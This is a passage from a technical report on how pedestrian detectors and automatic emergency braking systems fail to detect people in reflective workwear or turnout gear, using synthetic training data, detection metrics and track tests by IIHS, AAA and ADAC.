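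Photographs from the web are another source. In their survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) warn that pedestrian datasets may contain too little variety of dress. They describe a comparison in which general object detectors trained on large, varied collections of web and surveillance images could outperform specialised pedestrian detectors. Performance improved when the researchers trained first on the largest general collection and then on smaller ones closer to the intended use. News photographs of firefighters could help in the same way, but photographers tend to stand closer than an approaching car and choose a clear view, and their pictures include no lidar or radar data.

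Wörmann and colleagues also describe a training method that makes better use of existing examples. It adjusts the network so that its internal representations of different-looking pedestrians are similar to each other and very different from that of the background. In principle, this would discourage a detector from relying on particular clothes, but the method still needs some variety in the training images.

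Staged recordings give developers more control. A fire crew could kneel, crawl, carry a ladder and drag a hose in front of a parked vehicle while all its sensors recorded. Four postures, four directions, three distances and three kinds of lighting would make 144 combinations for one set of gear. Because the crew would wear real reflective strips and air cylinders, the recordings would capture their real effects on lidar and radar.

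Staged data can look more varied than they are. One minute of recording at ten frames per second gives 600 examples, nearly all of them alike. If every example comes from the same training yard, the detector may learn features of the yard. Developers should therefore keep some crews and some locations out of the training data and use them only for testing. They also can't safely stage scenes with a person in the path of a fast car. For such cases, Wörmann and colleagues recommend combining simulated scenes with real data.

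### What a game engine added to rare photographs

Simulators can also automatically label individual pixels in every image they produce, which is slow to do by hand. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (2021) used a driving simulator to build a dataset with the exact pixels and distance of each pedestrian. For several pedestrians, distances estimated from boxes differed by more than 20 metres from those based on the pixels.

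In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) used a game engine to improve detection of rare pedestrians. Their detectors are now old, but the experiment is still useful because it compares real and synthetic training images step by step.

They searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", and added selected pictures from an existing collection. This gave them 951 images of children running in the road, people tripping, motorcyclists performing stunts and similar scenes. They drew the bounding boxes by hand, then used half the images for training and half for testing.

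To obtain more training images, they used the Unity game engine to place four to eight computer-generated people in front of a photograph. They had 20 models, including men, women, cyclists and skateboarders, and 1,726 background images. Their software randomly varied the positions, poses and lighting. Because the software placed every figure, it could also produce the correct box around each one.

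Random placement gives many unconvincing scenes, so Huang and Ramanan trained a classifier to select the most realistic ones. For each image x, this classifier, called a discriminator, estimated the probability D(x) that the image was real. After training it on 500 real and 1,000 synthetic images, they generated another 8,000 synthetic images and kept those that best fooled it. They called these images "imposters". The method is based on the quantity

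V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_imposter[log(1 − D(x))],

where E means an average over the images named in the subscript. Training the discriminator increases V, because it pushes D(x) towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for synthetic ones. Selecting more convincing imposters reduces V. The two steps could alternate many times, but Huang and Ramanan found that one round worked well. The best number of imposters was about 500, roughly equal to the number of real training images.

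They then trained the detector first on synthetic images, next on a mixture of real images and imposters, and finally on real images alone. The last stage was a precaution in case the imposters' boxes differed from those in real photographs, since the discriminator had evaluated only the images.

The table gives the miss rate for each training strategy at a setting that produces an average of one false positive per ten images.

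| Training images, in order | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 83.49% |
| Rare real images only | 72.39% |
| Synthetic, then real | 48.45% |
| Synthetic, then real with imposters | 45.97% |
| Synthetic, then real with imposters, then real | 42.47% |

Neither synthetic nor real images worked well alone. Training on synthetic images before the rare real ones reduced the miss rate by 24 percentage points compared with using only the real ones. Adding the imposters and the final stage reduced it by another 6 points. Most of the benefit came from having plenty of synthetic images, and the rest from choosing the realistic ones.

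The best earlier detector missed 54.5 percent of the people in the same test. It was trained on Caltech, a standard collection of ordinary street scenes, so it differed from the new method in both design and training data. Huang and Ramanan partly separated these two factors by training their own network on Caltech alone. That network missed 58.82 percent, slightly more than the earlier detector, which suggests that the improvement came from the data. But the new method had also trained on real photographs from the same searches as the test images, an advantage unrelated to synthetic images.

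The Caltech result also suggests that a few hundred staged firefighter images are likely to be more useful when added to a large ordinary dataset than when used in place of it. The same network missed fewer unusual pedestrians after training on ordinary street scenes (58.82 percent) than after training only on the rare photographs (72.39 percent).

Specialised training may make a detector worse at finding ordinary pedestrians. Huang and Ramanan's final detector performed poorly on Caltech's ordinary scenes, and they suspected this was because the boxes in their rare images had different sizes and proportions. Developers who train a detector to find crawling firefighters would need to check that it still finds people walking along the pavement.

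The study is only indirect evidence about gear. Its searches targeted accidents and risky behaviour, so the images cover unusual poses and riders much better than protective clothing. It gives some reason to expect synthetic images to help with a kneeling or crawling firefighter, but less reason to expect help with a mask or a reflective coat. The best version still missed more than four people in ten.

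### Generated driving scenes

More recent systems generate scenes with a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes look and change. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that produces both camera and lidar data. Developers could describe a firefighter kneeling beside a hose in the rain and generate many versions of the scene, instead of building each figure by hand as they do in a game engine.

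A simulated scene may look convincing but contain the wrong sensor data. A world model trained on few recordings of reflective gear, or on data from older lidars with little glare, may leave out the false points that Gump and colleagues found around reflective objects. A detector trained on its output would not have learned to handle those points in real data. Game engines can make a similar error by drawing reflective strips as pale cloth. Developers can correct this by adding a physical model of the material and the sensor, but such an error is harder to find and correct in a neural network.

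Generated scenes also need accurate labels. One solution is to fix the position of every object in a layout, then generate video to match it. Nvidia's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams (2025) took this approach and reported that the generated video improved 3D object detection. This is encouraging for synthetic training in general, but vehicles greatly outnumber people in most driving data, so detection could improve overall without improving for people in gear.

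Neither Waymo's announcement nor Nvidia's results show better detection of real firefighters. A direct test would compare the same detector trained with and without generated firefighters, using real recordings of crews and places absent from both training sets. It should include a third version trained with a few hundred staged recordings, since these might help more than thousands of generated scenes.

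## Measuring how often people in gear are missed

To measure how often a detector misses firefighters, developers need labelled recordings that it has never trained on. They run the detector over the recordings, compare its boxes with the labels, and calculate

miss rate = people missed / people labelled.

The measured miss rate depends on which people evaluators count and how they set the detector, and a careless choice of either can make a dangerous detector look good.

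### Scoring a detector on recordings

Lowering a detector's confidence threshold lets it find more people but also produces more false positives. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 road workers and produces two false positives per hour. With a lower threshold, the same detector finds 95 but produces 60 false positives per hour. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. Developers should first decide how many false positives the car can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then compare miss rates. Huang and Ramanan allowed one false positive per ten images, which is fine for comparing detectors but far too many for driving, because a detector processing ten images per second would produce one every second.

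With the threshold fixed, developers can separate the results by clothing, load, posture, distance and light. They also have to compare people in otherwise similar conditions. If most road workers in a dataset stood 10 metres away in daylight, and most other pedestrians were 30 metres away at dusk, high-visibility vests would seem to help detection even if they harmed it. The background can also affect detection. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, gives examples of misses beside a light pole and in front of a dark vehicle. Firefighters often work in front of a fire engine, so a test should record what stands behind each person.

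Developers should count missed encounters as well as missed frames. An encounter is one person's passage through the car's view, which may last for hundreds of frames. For example, two detectors might be tested on ten firefighters, each of whom is in view for 100 frames. One detector misses ten scattered frames of every firefighter, while the other finds nine firefighters in every frame and never finds the tenth. Both miss 10 percent of frames. Tracking software can usually bridge the first detector's short gaps, but the second detector gives it nothing to track for the tenth firefighter. A useful rule would count an encounter as a miss unless the detector has found the person steadily by the time the car must start braking.

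### How average precision can hide a group

Most research papers report average precision (AP) instead of a miss rate. It combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of people present that it finds, which equals one minus the miss rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AP is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

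AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr.

In this example, an image contains four people and a detector makes four reports. In order of confidence, the reports are correct, correct, false and correct, and the detector misses the fourth person. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first person, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed person counts as zero. The AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the 100-point scale that many papers use. Papers differ slightly in how they draw the precision-recall curve.

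AP combines results from all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one. Errors other than missed people, including false positives and wrong labels, also lower AP, so an AP of 69 does not mean that the detector misses 31 percent of people.

An average over everyone can hide a very bad result for a small group. In this invented test, the detector produces no false positives, so AP equals the percentage of people found.

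| Group | People | Found | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing | 980 | 970 | 99.0 |
| Turnout gear | 20 | 5 | 25.0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 975 | 97.5 |

The detector misses 15 of the 20 firefighters but still scores 97.5 overall. Finding all 20 would raise that score by only 1.5 points, so a developer who tracks only the overall score has little reason to look for the problem.

Where a dataset has no separate class for people in gear, a miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate is easier to interpret than average precision (AP). AP also depends on the number of false positives, and a false positive has no real person whose clothing could be labelled, so developers can't tell whether to count it against the score for turnout gear or the score for ordinary clothes.

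### Results for rare kinds of pedestrian

The closest published results for people in work clothing come from research on "long-tailed 3D detection", which deals with driving data where a few classes are very common and many others are rare. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) extends a 2022 study by Peri, Ramanan and others. Ma, Peri and colleagues trained and tested detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, keeping separate the pedestrian types that the standard challenge merges. As in that challenge, they judged detections by the distance between box centres, and they averaged the AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

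Their method runs a lidar detector and a camera detector separately. It projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image and pairs them with the camera boxes they overlap. If the two detectors assign different classes, the method keeps the lidar's position and the camera's label, because similar shapes are easier to tell apart in camera images. If the classes match, it combines the confidence scores.

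In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested another combination of lidar and cameras on the same dataset. Their camera detector was trained on over 10 billion image-text pairs and searches for whatever a written prompt describes, such as "a construction worker". The table compares both methods with CMT, an earlier camera and lidar detector that Ma and colleagues included in their tests.

| Class | CMT | Ma and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
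|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| Construction worker | 34.4 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| Stroller | 0.9 | 45.4 | 40.1 |
| Personal mobility device | 4.1 | 42.3 | not reported |
| Child | 4.7 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Police officer | 7.3 | 16.1 | not reported |

Neither paper scores wheelchairs separately. Yang and colleagues group them with scooters as personal mobility devices. The stroller score is for the stroller itself, so it doesn't measure how often a detector finds the person pushing it.

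The newer methods did much better than CMT on every rare class, and much of the gain came from images collected outside the driving dataset. When Yang and colleagues replaced their camera detector with one trained on driving images, the average for the rarest classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2. This supports training detectors on web photographs of firefighters. However, their full system is too slow to run in a moving car, so they recommend it for labelling recordings.

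Distance makes the gap wider. For people within 30 metres, Ma and colleagues scored 90.2 for adults, 65.6 for construction workers and 18.7 for police officers. Beyond 30 metres, the scores fell to 63.9, 15.8 and zero. The tests seem to have included pedestrians only up to 40 metres away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under three seconds. Yang and colleagues also tested their method on private recordings, mostly from US highways, at distances up to 230 metres. It scored 68.7 for people and 87.2 for vehicles. The few people on highways may well be road workers or emergency crews.

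The police result is unreliable because nuScenes has so few officers, and only some of them are in the part used for testing. Repeatedly mislabelling just one officer could change the detector's score considerably.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences either. nuScenes has about twice as many boxes for children as for strollers, yet strollers score higher. A stroller has a distinctive shape, while a child looks much like an adult, and Ma and colleagues point out that a small child near the camera can resemble a tall adult further away. Police officers also look like other adults, so their low score may reflect wrong labels more than missed people.

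### Missed or only mislabelled

Ma and colleagues tried to measure this confusion with a more lenient version of AP. Standard AP counts a "construction worker" box around an ordinary adult as a false positive. The lenient version ignores that box because it surrounds a pedestrian, which raised the construction-worker score from 63.9 to 73.5. Ignoring "construction worker" boxes around any labelled object, including vehicles and cones, raised it to 76.5.

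About ten points of the shortfall therefore come from labelling other pedestrians as construction workers. The opposite error matters more here, and the lenient score still counts a construction worker as missed if the detector finds him but labels him "adult".

A separate analysis covers that error but not complete misses. Using an earlier version of their method, Ma and colleagues took detections within 2 metres of a labelled object and checked which class the detector had assigned. Rare kinds of pedestrian were most often mislabelled as "adult". In one example from the newer method, the lidar detector labelled a police officer "adult" and the camera detector labelled the same officer "construction worker", so the final label was wrong although both had found a person. *SemLT3D* (2026) notes that an officer's reflective vest can be indistinguishable from a construction worker's, which probably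 explains the camera detector's mistake.

Ma and colleagues also report that their lidar detector, before they combined it with a camera, had an average recall of 95.5 percent across all pedestrians. This suggests that the detector rarely misses pedestrians completely, but it is almost no help in estimating how often it misses police officers, who account for only about 0.3 percent of pedestrian boxes in nuScenes. The recall figure also seems to include very low-confidence detections, many of which a car would have to ignore to avoid constant false alarms.

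To separate the two errors, a test should first check whether the detector reported any kind of person at the right place, and only then check the label. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 police officers and labels 20 correctly, labels 70 "adult" or "construction worker", and reports nothing for the other 10. Its miss rate is 80 percent for the police class but 10 percent for people. The police miss rate matters for obeying an officer's hand signals, and the person miss rate matters for not hitting the officer. The published AP figures don't show whether a detector mislabels most officers, as this one does, or fails to detect most of them at all.

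The way a system combines its sensors can itself cause complete misses. Ma and colleagues discard any camera detection that has no matching lidar detection, treating it as probably false. In their examples of failures, this removed largely hidden cars that the camera detector had found but the lidar detector had missed. A firefighter in a dark coat that returns little laser light could be missed in the same way.

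### Firefighters and carried loads

A very limited search found no published measurement of how often a self-driving car's detector misses firefighters. The nearest papers, *A Deep Learning Framework for Detection of Targets in Thermal Images* and *Integrating Deep Learning and Augmented Reality to Enhance Situational Awareness*, describe tools that help fire crews understand their surroundings. Their results don't show what a car's detector would do as the car approaches a crew.

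Developers could start with little effort by using text prompts, as Yang and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues did not search for firefighters, whom nuScenes does not label, but developers could run the same kind of detector over their own recordings with the prompt "a firefighter". After people had checked the results, the developers could measure how many of those firefighters the car's own detector had missed. This would probably underestimate how often the car misses firefighters, because those whom both detectors fail to recognise would never enter the test.

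Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) directly measured the effect of a simulated load on pedestrian detection in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*. They trained a small camera detector on a public collection of street images. They then ran it on test images with and without a picture of a cardboard box pasted over each pedestrian's upper body, scaled to the person's size. Because the images were otherwise identical, any difference in detection was due to the box.

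AP for pedestrians fell from 87.4 to 79.1, and average confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.70. In 8.3 percent of frames, the detector lost the pedestrian entirely. It still found most people with their chest and face covered, which fits the finding in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that hidden hips and legs harm detection more than a hidden head. But a pasted box is a crude imitation of a carried one, because it has no hands around it and casts no shadow, and a person carrying a heavy box leans and walks differently.

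Henriksson and colleagues also trained a detector to find only the lower half of the body. In the images with boxes, it was more confident than the ordinary detector in 60 percent of cases. They suggest running such detectors together, so that one can find a pair of legs when another can't find a whole person. This might help detect someone carrying a large box, but it would do little to help detect a firefighter kneeling with her legs folded beneath her.

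### Testing without labels

Labelling limits how much a developer can test. Ansys (2020) estimates that one hour of driving footage takes about 800 hours of human work to label. Hologram, a tool from Koopman's company Edge Case Research, avoids labelling by comparing a detector's outputs with each other.

The tool runs the detector on the original video. It then blurs or sharpens the video slightly, so that a human viewer can still recognise everything, and runs the detector again. It compares the two sets of detections frame by frame. Small differences are normal, but a large one marks a weak detection, where the detector was probably close to missing the object in the original video. Engineers inspect only the marked frames and note possible causes, such as glare or low contrast.

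For instance, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might find a worker with a confidence of 0.55, which falls to 0.30 after a slight blur. An ordinary test on the original frame would record a success, but a little dirt on the lens could make the detector miss the worker. Koopman's NASA slides report that blur, poor focus and haze cause significant problems for these networks. Light smoke near a fire could have an effect similar to haze.

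This method can only find detections that change. If the detector misses a firefighter in both the original and the altered video, the two results agree and the tool marks nothing. The tool may still catch the miss if the detector finds her in a few frames and then loses her. Otherwise developers need an independent source, such as lidar. The number of marked frames is also not a miss rate, because the tool marks some weak detections that are correct and fails to mark some misses.

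Little evidence links Hologram to the detector that missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest, though the connection is often made. Ansys, which sells software built on Hologram, describes the tool and the missed worker in the same article but doesn't state that Hologram found the failure. Koopman doesn't name the tool in his account of the failure, and his 2018 slides present Hologram without mentioning the vest. In newer slides, Koopman (2026) lists people dressed in yellow as an example of a common object with a novel attribute. A brief search found no peer-reviewed account.

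### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a detector finds every firefighter in a test. How small its true miss rate is likely to be depends on the number of encounters. If the detector misses each firefighter with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is

P(no misses) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

A detector that misses 1 percent of firefighters has a 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495 probability, or slightly less than 5 percent, of missing none in 299 independent encounters. A worse detector would have an even lower probability. Zero misses in 299 independent encounters therefore supports a miss rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

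For a small miss rate p, the test needs roughly 3/p encounters without a miss, so supporting a claim of less than 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. A single miss makes the test longer, and developers would need to have planned for 473 encounters to still support the 1 percent claim. Koopman applies similar reasoning to road testing and recommends driving three to ten times the distance expected between serious mishaps.

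The calculation fails for 299 frames of one firefighter. At ten frames per second, they cover only 30 seconds, during which her coat, the background and probably her posture hardly change. If the detector finds her in the first frame, it will very likely find her in the next. Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations such data are worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

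where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same encounter. Here n and m are both 299. If ρ is 0.9, n_eff is about 1.1, so the whole recording is worth little more than a single observation. Finding one firefighter in one independent encounter rules out only miss rates above 95 percent.

Separate encounters can also be less independent than they look. If 299 firefighters from one department all wear the same model of coat, the test may reveal very little about a department whose coats are a different colour. Recording them all in one training yard on one night would cause a similar problem.

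The 1 percent claim also applies only to the mixture of people and conditions in the test. To support it separately for each of the 144 combinations of posture, direction, distance and lighting in the earlier staging example, developers would need about 43,000 encounters. They can reduce the work by concentrating on the combinations most likely to fail, such as a firefighter kneeling at night with her back to the car. If they retrain the detector on a recording of a miss, they need new encounters for the next test, since the detector may have learned to recognise that firefighter.

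## Track tests of automatic braking with reflective clothing

Track tests measure whether a car would stop for a person, whereas recordings can only show whether a detector finds one. Engineers drive a car with pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) towards a dummy crossing its path and record whether the car stops without the driver braking.

### How a track test works

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes a typical set-up. A 1.8-metre-tall dummy with moving limbs stands on a low, self-propelled platform, which uses satellite positioning to stay within 5 centimetres of its planned path. The car approaches at 40 km/h (25 mph). The dummy starts 4 metres to one side of the car's centreline, speeds up over the first metre and then crosses at a walking pace of 5 km/h. If nothing slows the car, the middle of its bumper hits the dummy. The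 dummy sets off roughly 3.6 seconds before that impact, when the car is about 40 metres away.

The test driver holds the accelerator steady until the car gives a warning, then releases it within half a second, and does not brake or steer. A force sensor on the brake pedal confirms that the driver did not brake. If the car or the dummy goes outside set limits for speed and position, the engineers discard the run and repeat it. They record where the car gave a warning, where it braked, and how fast it was going if it hit the dummy.

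The distances matter because braking at 40 km/h leaves little room for delay. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a stops in

d = v² / (2a).

If a is 9.8 m/s², close to the hardest braking in most of these tests, d is 6.3 metres. Brakes also take a moment to reach full force. In one night run, a Honda Accord began braking 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. In another, it began braking at 8.9 metres and stopped 1.1 metres short. Before braking, the car covers the 3 metres between those two points in about a quarter of a second.

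### Reflective strips on black clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether reflective strips on the limbs, which help drivers recognise a walking person, also help automatic braking. Their IIHS study is the source of the warning that high-visibility clothing may prevent cars from detecting people.

The tests used three small SUVs from the 2023 model year. An adult dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothing, black clothing with a retroreflective running jacket, black clothing with 3-centimetre retroreflective strips on the limbs and main joints, or white clothing. The crosswalk had either no added light, 10 lux or 20 lux. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface, and the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux for crosswalks. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some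 runs and from the far side in others.

That made 24 combinations with low-beam headlamps. Two more used the black outfit with high beams and no street lighting. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, stopping early if two runs in a row gave a clear result, such as almost no slowing. They made 167 runs in total at 40 km/h.

For each run, they calculated

speed reduction = (speed when braking began − speed at impact) / speed when braking began.

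A value below 100 percent means the car hit the dummy. The table gives the average for each outfit and lighting level, with both crossing directions combined.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Black, high beams | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | not tested | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | not tested | 62% | 0% | 0% |
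| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 68% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | not tested | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | not tested | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | not tested | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | not tested | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its runs and the CX-5 in 88 percent. The Forester hit it in one of 53 runs, when the dummy wore reflective strips in 10 lux of light.

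The CX-5 provides the clearest evidence against the strips. It slowed for the black outfit at every lighting level, but never for the same outfit with strips added. Kidd and Spivey did not run significance tests, but they tested the strips in six combinations of lighting and crossing direction, probably with at least 12 runs in total. A car with a one in four chance of slowing in each run would go all 12 runs without slowing only about 3 percent of the time (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

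Under low beams without street lighting, the CR-V did not slow for any outfit, so those runs provide no evidence about the strips' effect. With 20 lux of street lighting, it slowed by 39 percent for black clothing and 62 percent for white, but not at all for the strips or the jacket. In that light, the reflective material seems to have made the braking worse.

Without street lighting, however, the CX-5 slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothing. The position of the material may matter, because the jacket makes the upper body one bright shape while strips divide the body into separate pieces. Kidd and Spivey mention this possibility but did not establish the cause.

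Radar doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Every car had at least one forward-facing camera, and two of the three also had radar. Subaru has long built its system around a pair of cameras, so the cars with radar were probably the Honda and the Mazda. If so, both cars failed to brake for the dummy with reflective strips despite having radar.

The headlamp setting made a more consistent difference. The CR-V and CX-5 both slowed much more for black clothing under high beams than under low beams. An earlier and broader study by Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, found the same tendency. Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. For example, the CR-V slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, which is hard to explain except by chance in a few runs or a quirk of the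 lighting.

### A full high-visibility outfit

Road workers rarely wear reflective strips on black fabric, so AAA tested braking with its dummy in an ANSI Class 3 outfit (a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material) and in ordinary non-reflective clothes. AAA has a direct interest in the result because its own roadside crews wear this kind of outfit. AASHTO Journal reports that vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 US roadside assistance workers a year between 2020 and 2024.

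The four cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Dealers recalibrated the sensors on all the cars except the Tesla, because its manufacturer said this was unnecessary. At night the cars used low beams on a track without street lighting. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

| Car | Night, ordinary | Night, Class 3 | Day, ordinary | Day, Class 3 |
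|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The night totals of 12 and 13 combine cars that behaved very differently, so their similarity doesn't show that clothing made no difference. When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the Accord warned and braked in three of its five night runs and avoided two collisions. With the dummy in Class 3 clothing, the Accord did neither and hit it at full speed every time. The Camry avoided every collision with either outfit, warning about 20 to 24 metres from the dummy and braking at about 13 metres.

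The Malibu did better with the Class 3 outfit, avoiding three collisions instead of one. In the runs where it warned, it also warned earlier, at an average of 14.3 metres compared with 10.8. But it did not brake earlier. In the two Class 3 runs with the earliest warnings, it still braked too late, starting at only 6.5 and 6.1 metres and hitting the dummy at 33 and 17 km/h.

The Model 3 avoided four collisions at night when the dummy wore ordinary clothing and all five when it wore Class 3 reflective clothing. The car warned the driver at around 26 metres but did not brake until the dummy was about 2 to 5 metres away. By then it had already lost speed, because an electric car slows by itself when the driver lifts off the accelerator. The avoided collisions therefore depended partly on the driver responding to the warning.

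In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. AAA attributes the three near misses to the car slowing after the driver released the accelerator. Even at its peak of 0.2 g, this slowing would take about 30 metres to stop the car, and the warnings came at 24 to 27 metres, so the dummy had probably walked clear before the car arrived. When the dummy wore the Class 3 outfit, the car applied its brakes in every run and avoided a collision in four.

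In daylight, the other three cars, including the Accord, avoided every collision, whichever outfit was used. The Accord failed with the fluorescent outfit only in the dark, when the reflective material returned the light of its headlamps, so the colour itself was not the obstacle. By contrast, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble with bright yellow clothing.

Overall, night performance has improved greatly since 2019, when earlier versions of the same four models did not warn or brake in any of 16 night runs with ordinary clothing.

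### How much the Accord's failures prove

The Accord avoided two of five collisions at night in ordinary clothing and none of five in Class 3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if clothing made no difference. Under that assumption, any two of the ten runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 45 ways to choose two runs from ten, and in 10 of them both runs come from the five with ordinary clothing. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which both successes come from the Class 3 runs:

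p = (10 + 10) / 45 ≈ 0.44.

A difference this large would therefore arise by chance almost half the time. Comparing the number of runs in which the car braked at all (three versus none) lowers p to about 0.17, which is still weak evidence.

Part of the reason is that the Accord avoided a collision in only two of its five runs with ordinary clothing, so even total failure with Class 3 clothing could not produce a small p. With five runs per outfit, the car would have needed to avoid a collision in at least four of the runs with ordinary clothing for a drop to zero to give a p below 0.05. If it kept avoiding a collision in 40 percent of runs with ordinary clothing and in none with Class 3, 15 runs per outfit would give a p of about 0.02.

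The Malibu's improvement is no more certain. The difference between one avoided collision and three has a p-value of about 0.52, so it doesn't show that the clothing helped.

The Accord avoided all five collisions with the Class 3 dummy by day and none at night, which gives a much smaller p of about 0.008. But it also did worse at night when the dummy wore ordinary clothing, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the reflective material from that of darkness.

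The five runs in each condition may not have been independent either, because they all used the same car, dummy and track. An unnoticed fault in the Accord could have affected all five.

The IIHS results make it more plausible that the effect is real. The CR-V, also a Honda, did not slow for reflective clothing under lighting in which it slowed for plain black, and the CX-5 did not slow for the strips at any lighting level. The two studies used different outfits and test teams but found similar failures. If the two Hondas share much of their software, though, they count as little more than one example. It is reasonable to conclude that limb strips can stop some PAEB systems from responding at night, and that the Accord's is probably one of them. The two studies covered only seven models, too few to estimate how many cars on the road have the same weakness.

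### Vests, work trousers and a school bag

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC announced results for six more cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest at night. When the dummy wore the standard workwear that builders, police and rescue services use, almost all the cars detected it too late or not at all.

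Both outfits were reflective, but a vest covers only the upper body, whereas full workwear usually has strips on the trousers as well. An ADAC spokesman told dpa-AFX's *Stichprobe* (2026) that the club's experts suspected that strips close to the ground caused the difference. This agrees with the finding in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that detectors depend heavily on the hips and legs, and with the test in which the CX-5 responded to a jacket but not to limb strips. But low strips do not prevent every system from braking, since the Camry stopped for AAA's reflective shirt and trousers in all five night runs.

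ADAC tested each car at the highest speed at which it could still avoid a dummy without high-visibility clothing. At that speed a car has so little margin that detecting the dummy slightly later causes a collision. The results therefore don't show that these cars would hit a worker at lower speeds. Lack of margin doesn't fully explain the failures, however, because the cars passed the test with the vest. The test speeds differed between cars, so the results can't be used to rank them. ADAC's announcement does not give the number of runs.

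All six cars detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. This seems to be the only one of these tests to include a carried load. Because the clothing and the bag changed together, the test can't show which of them caused the failures. Only the CLA detected the child dummy in reflective clothing when it ran out from behind a parked car. According to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, even the CLA warned too late or braked too little to avoid hitting the adult in workwear.

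ADAC blames the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and expects that updates could fix many of the cars. This is plausible because both cars with only cameras and cars with cameras and radar had problems. But Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* notes that ADAC did not determine the cause for individual cars. The software could also misclassify a person because the reflective strips are overexposed in the camera image, and an update might then only partly help.

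### How far the results apply to a firefighter

ADAC concludes that these cars cannot recognise a rescue worker on the road in the dark. The evidence suggests this is true for a worker who walks upright across the road in reflective workwear, at least near the highest speed at which each car can avoid a collision. A firefighter in turnout gear has some of the same features. A black turnout coat with reflective bands looks more like the IIHS dummy in black clothing and strips than like a road worker in fluorescent yellow. Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips might be less disruptive on fluorescent fabric than on black, but this would not help firefighters in dark coats.

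None of the dummies wore a mask, helmet or air cylinder, and none carried a ladder or hose. They all crossed the road upright, so the tests did not cover someone kneeling, crawling or standing still facing away from traffic. The tests also did not include smoke, spray or the flashing lights of a fire engine. Any of these factors could make detection harder, but their effects may not add up. For example, a car that already fails to detect a person wearing reflective strips may do no worse when that person also wears a mask.

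The two American studies are also limited by their test speed of 40 km/h, since the car approaching the firefighter in the opening example travels at 50. Its braking distance is (50/40)², or about 1.56, times as long, and even perfect braking at 1 g would take nearly 10 metres. The Accord began braking at 8.9 and 9.9 metres in its two successful night stops. At 50 km/h, braking from those distances would probably have been too late.

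The tests did not include driverless vehicles, but the same method would work for them. A developer could dress a standard dummy in turnout gear and breathing apparatus and move it across a robotaxi's path. Simulating a kneeling firefighter would require a different type of dummy.

### Dummies in official tests

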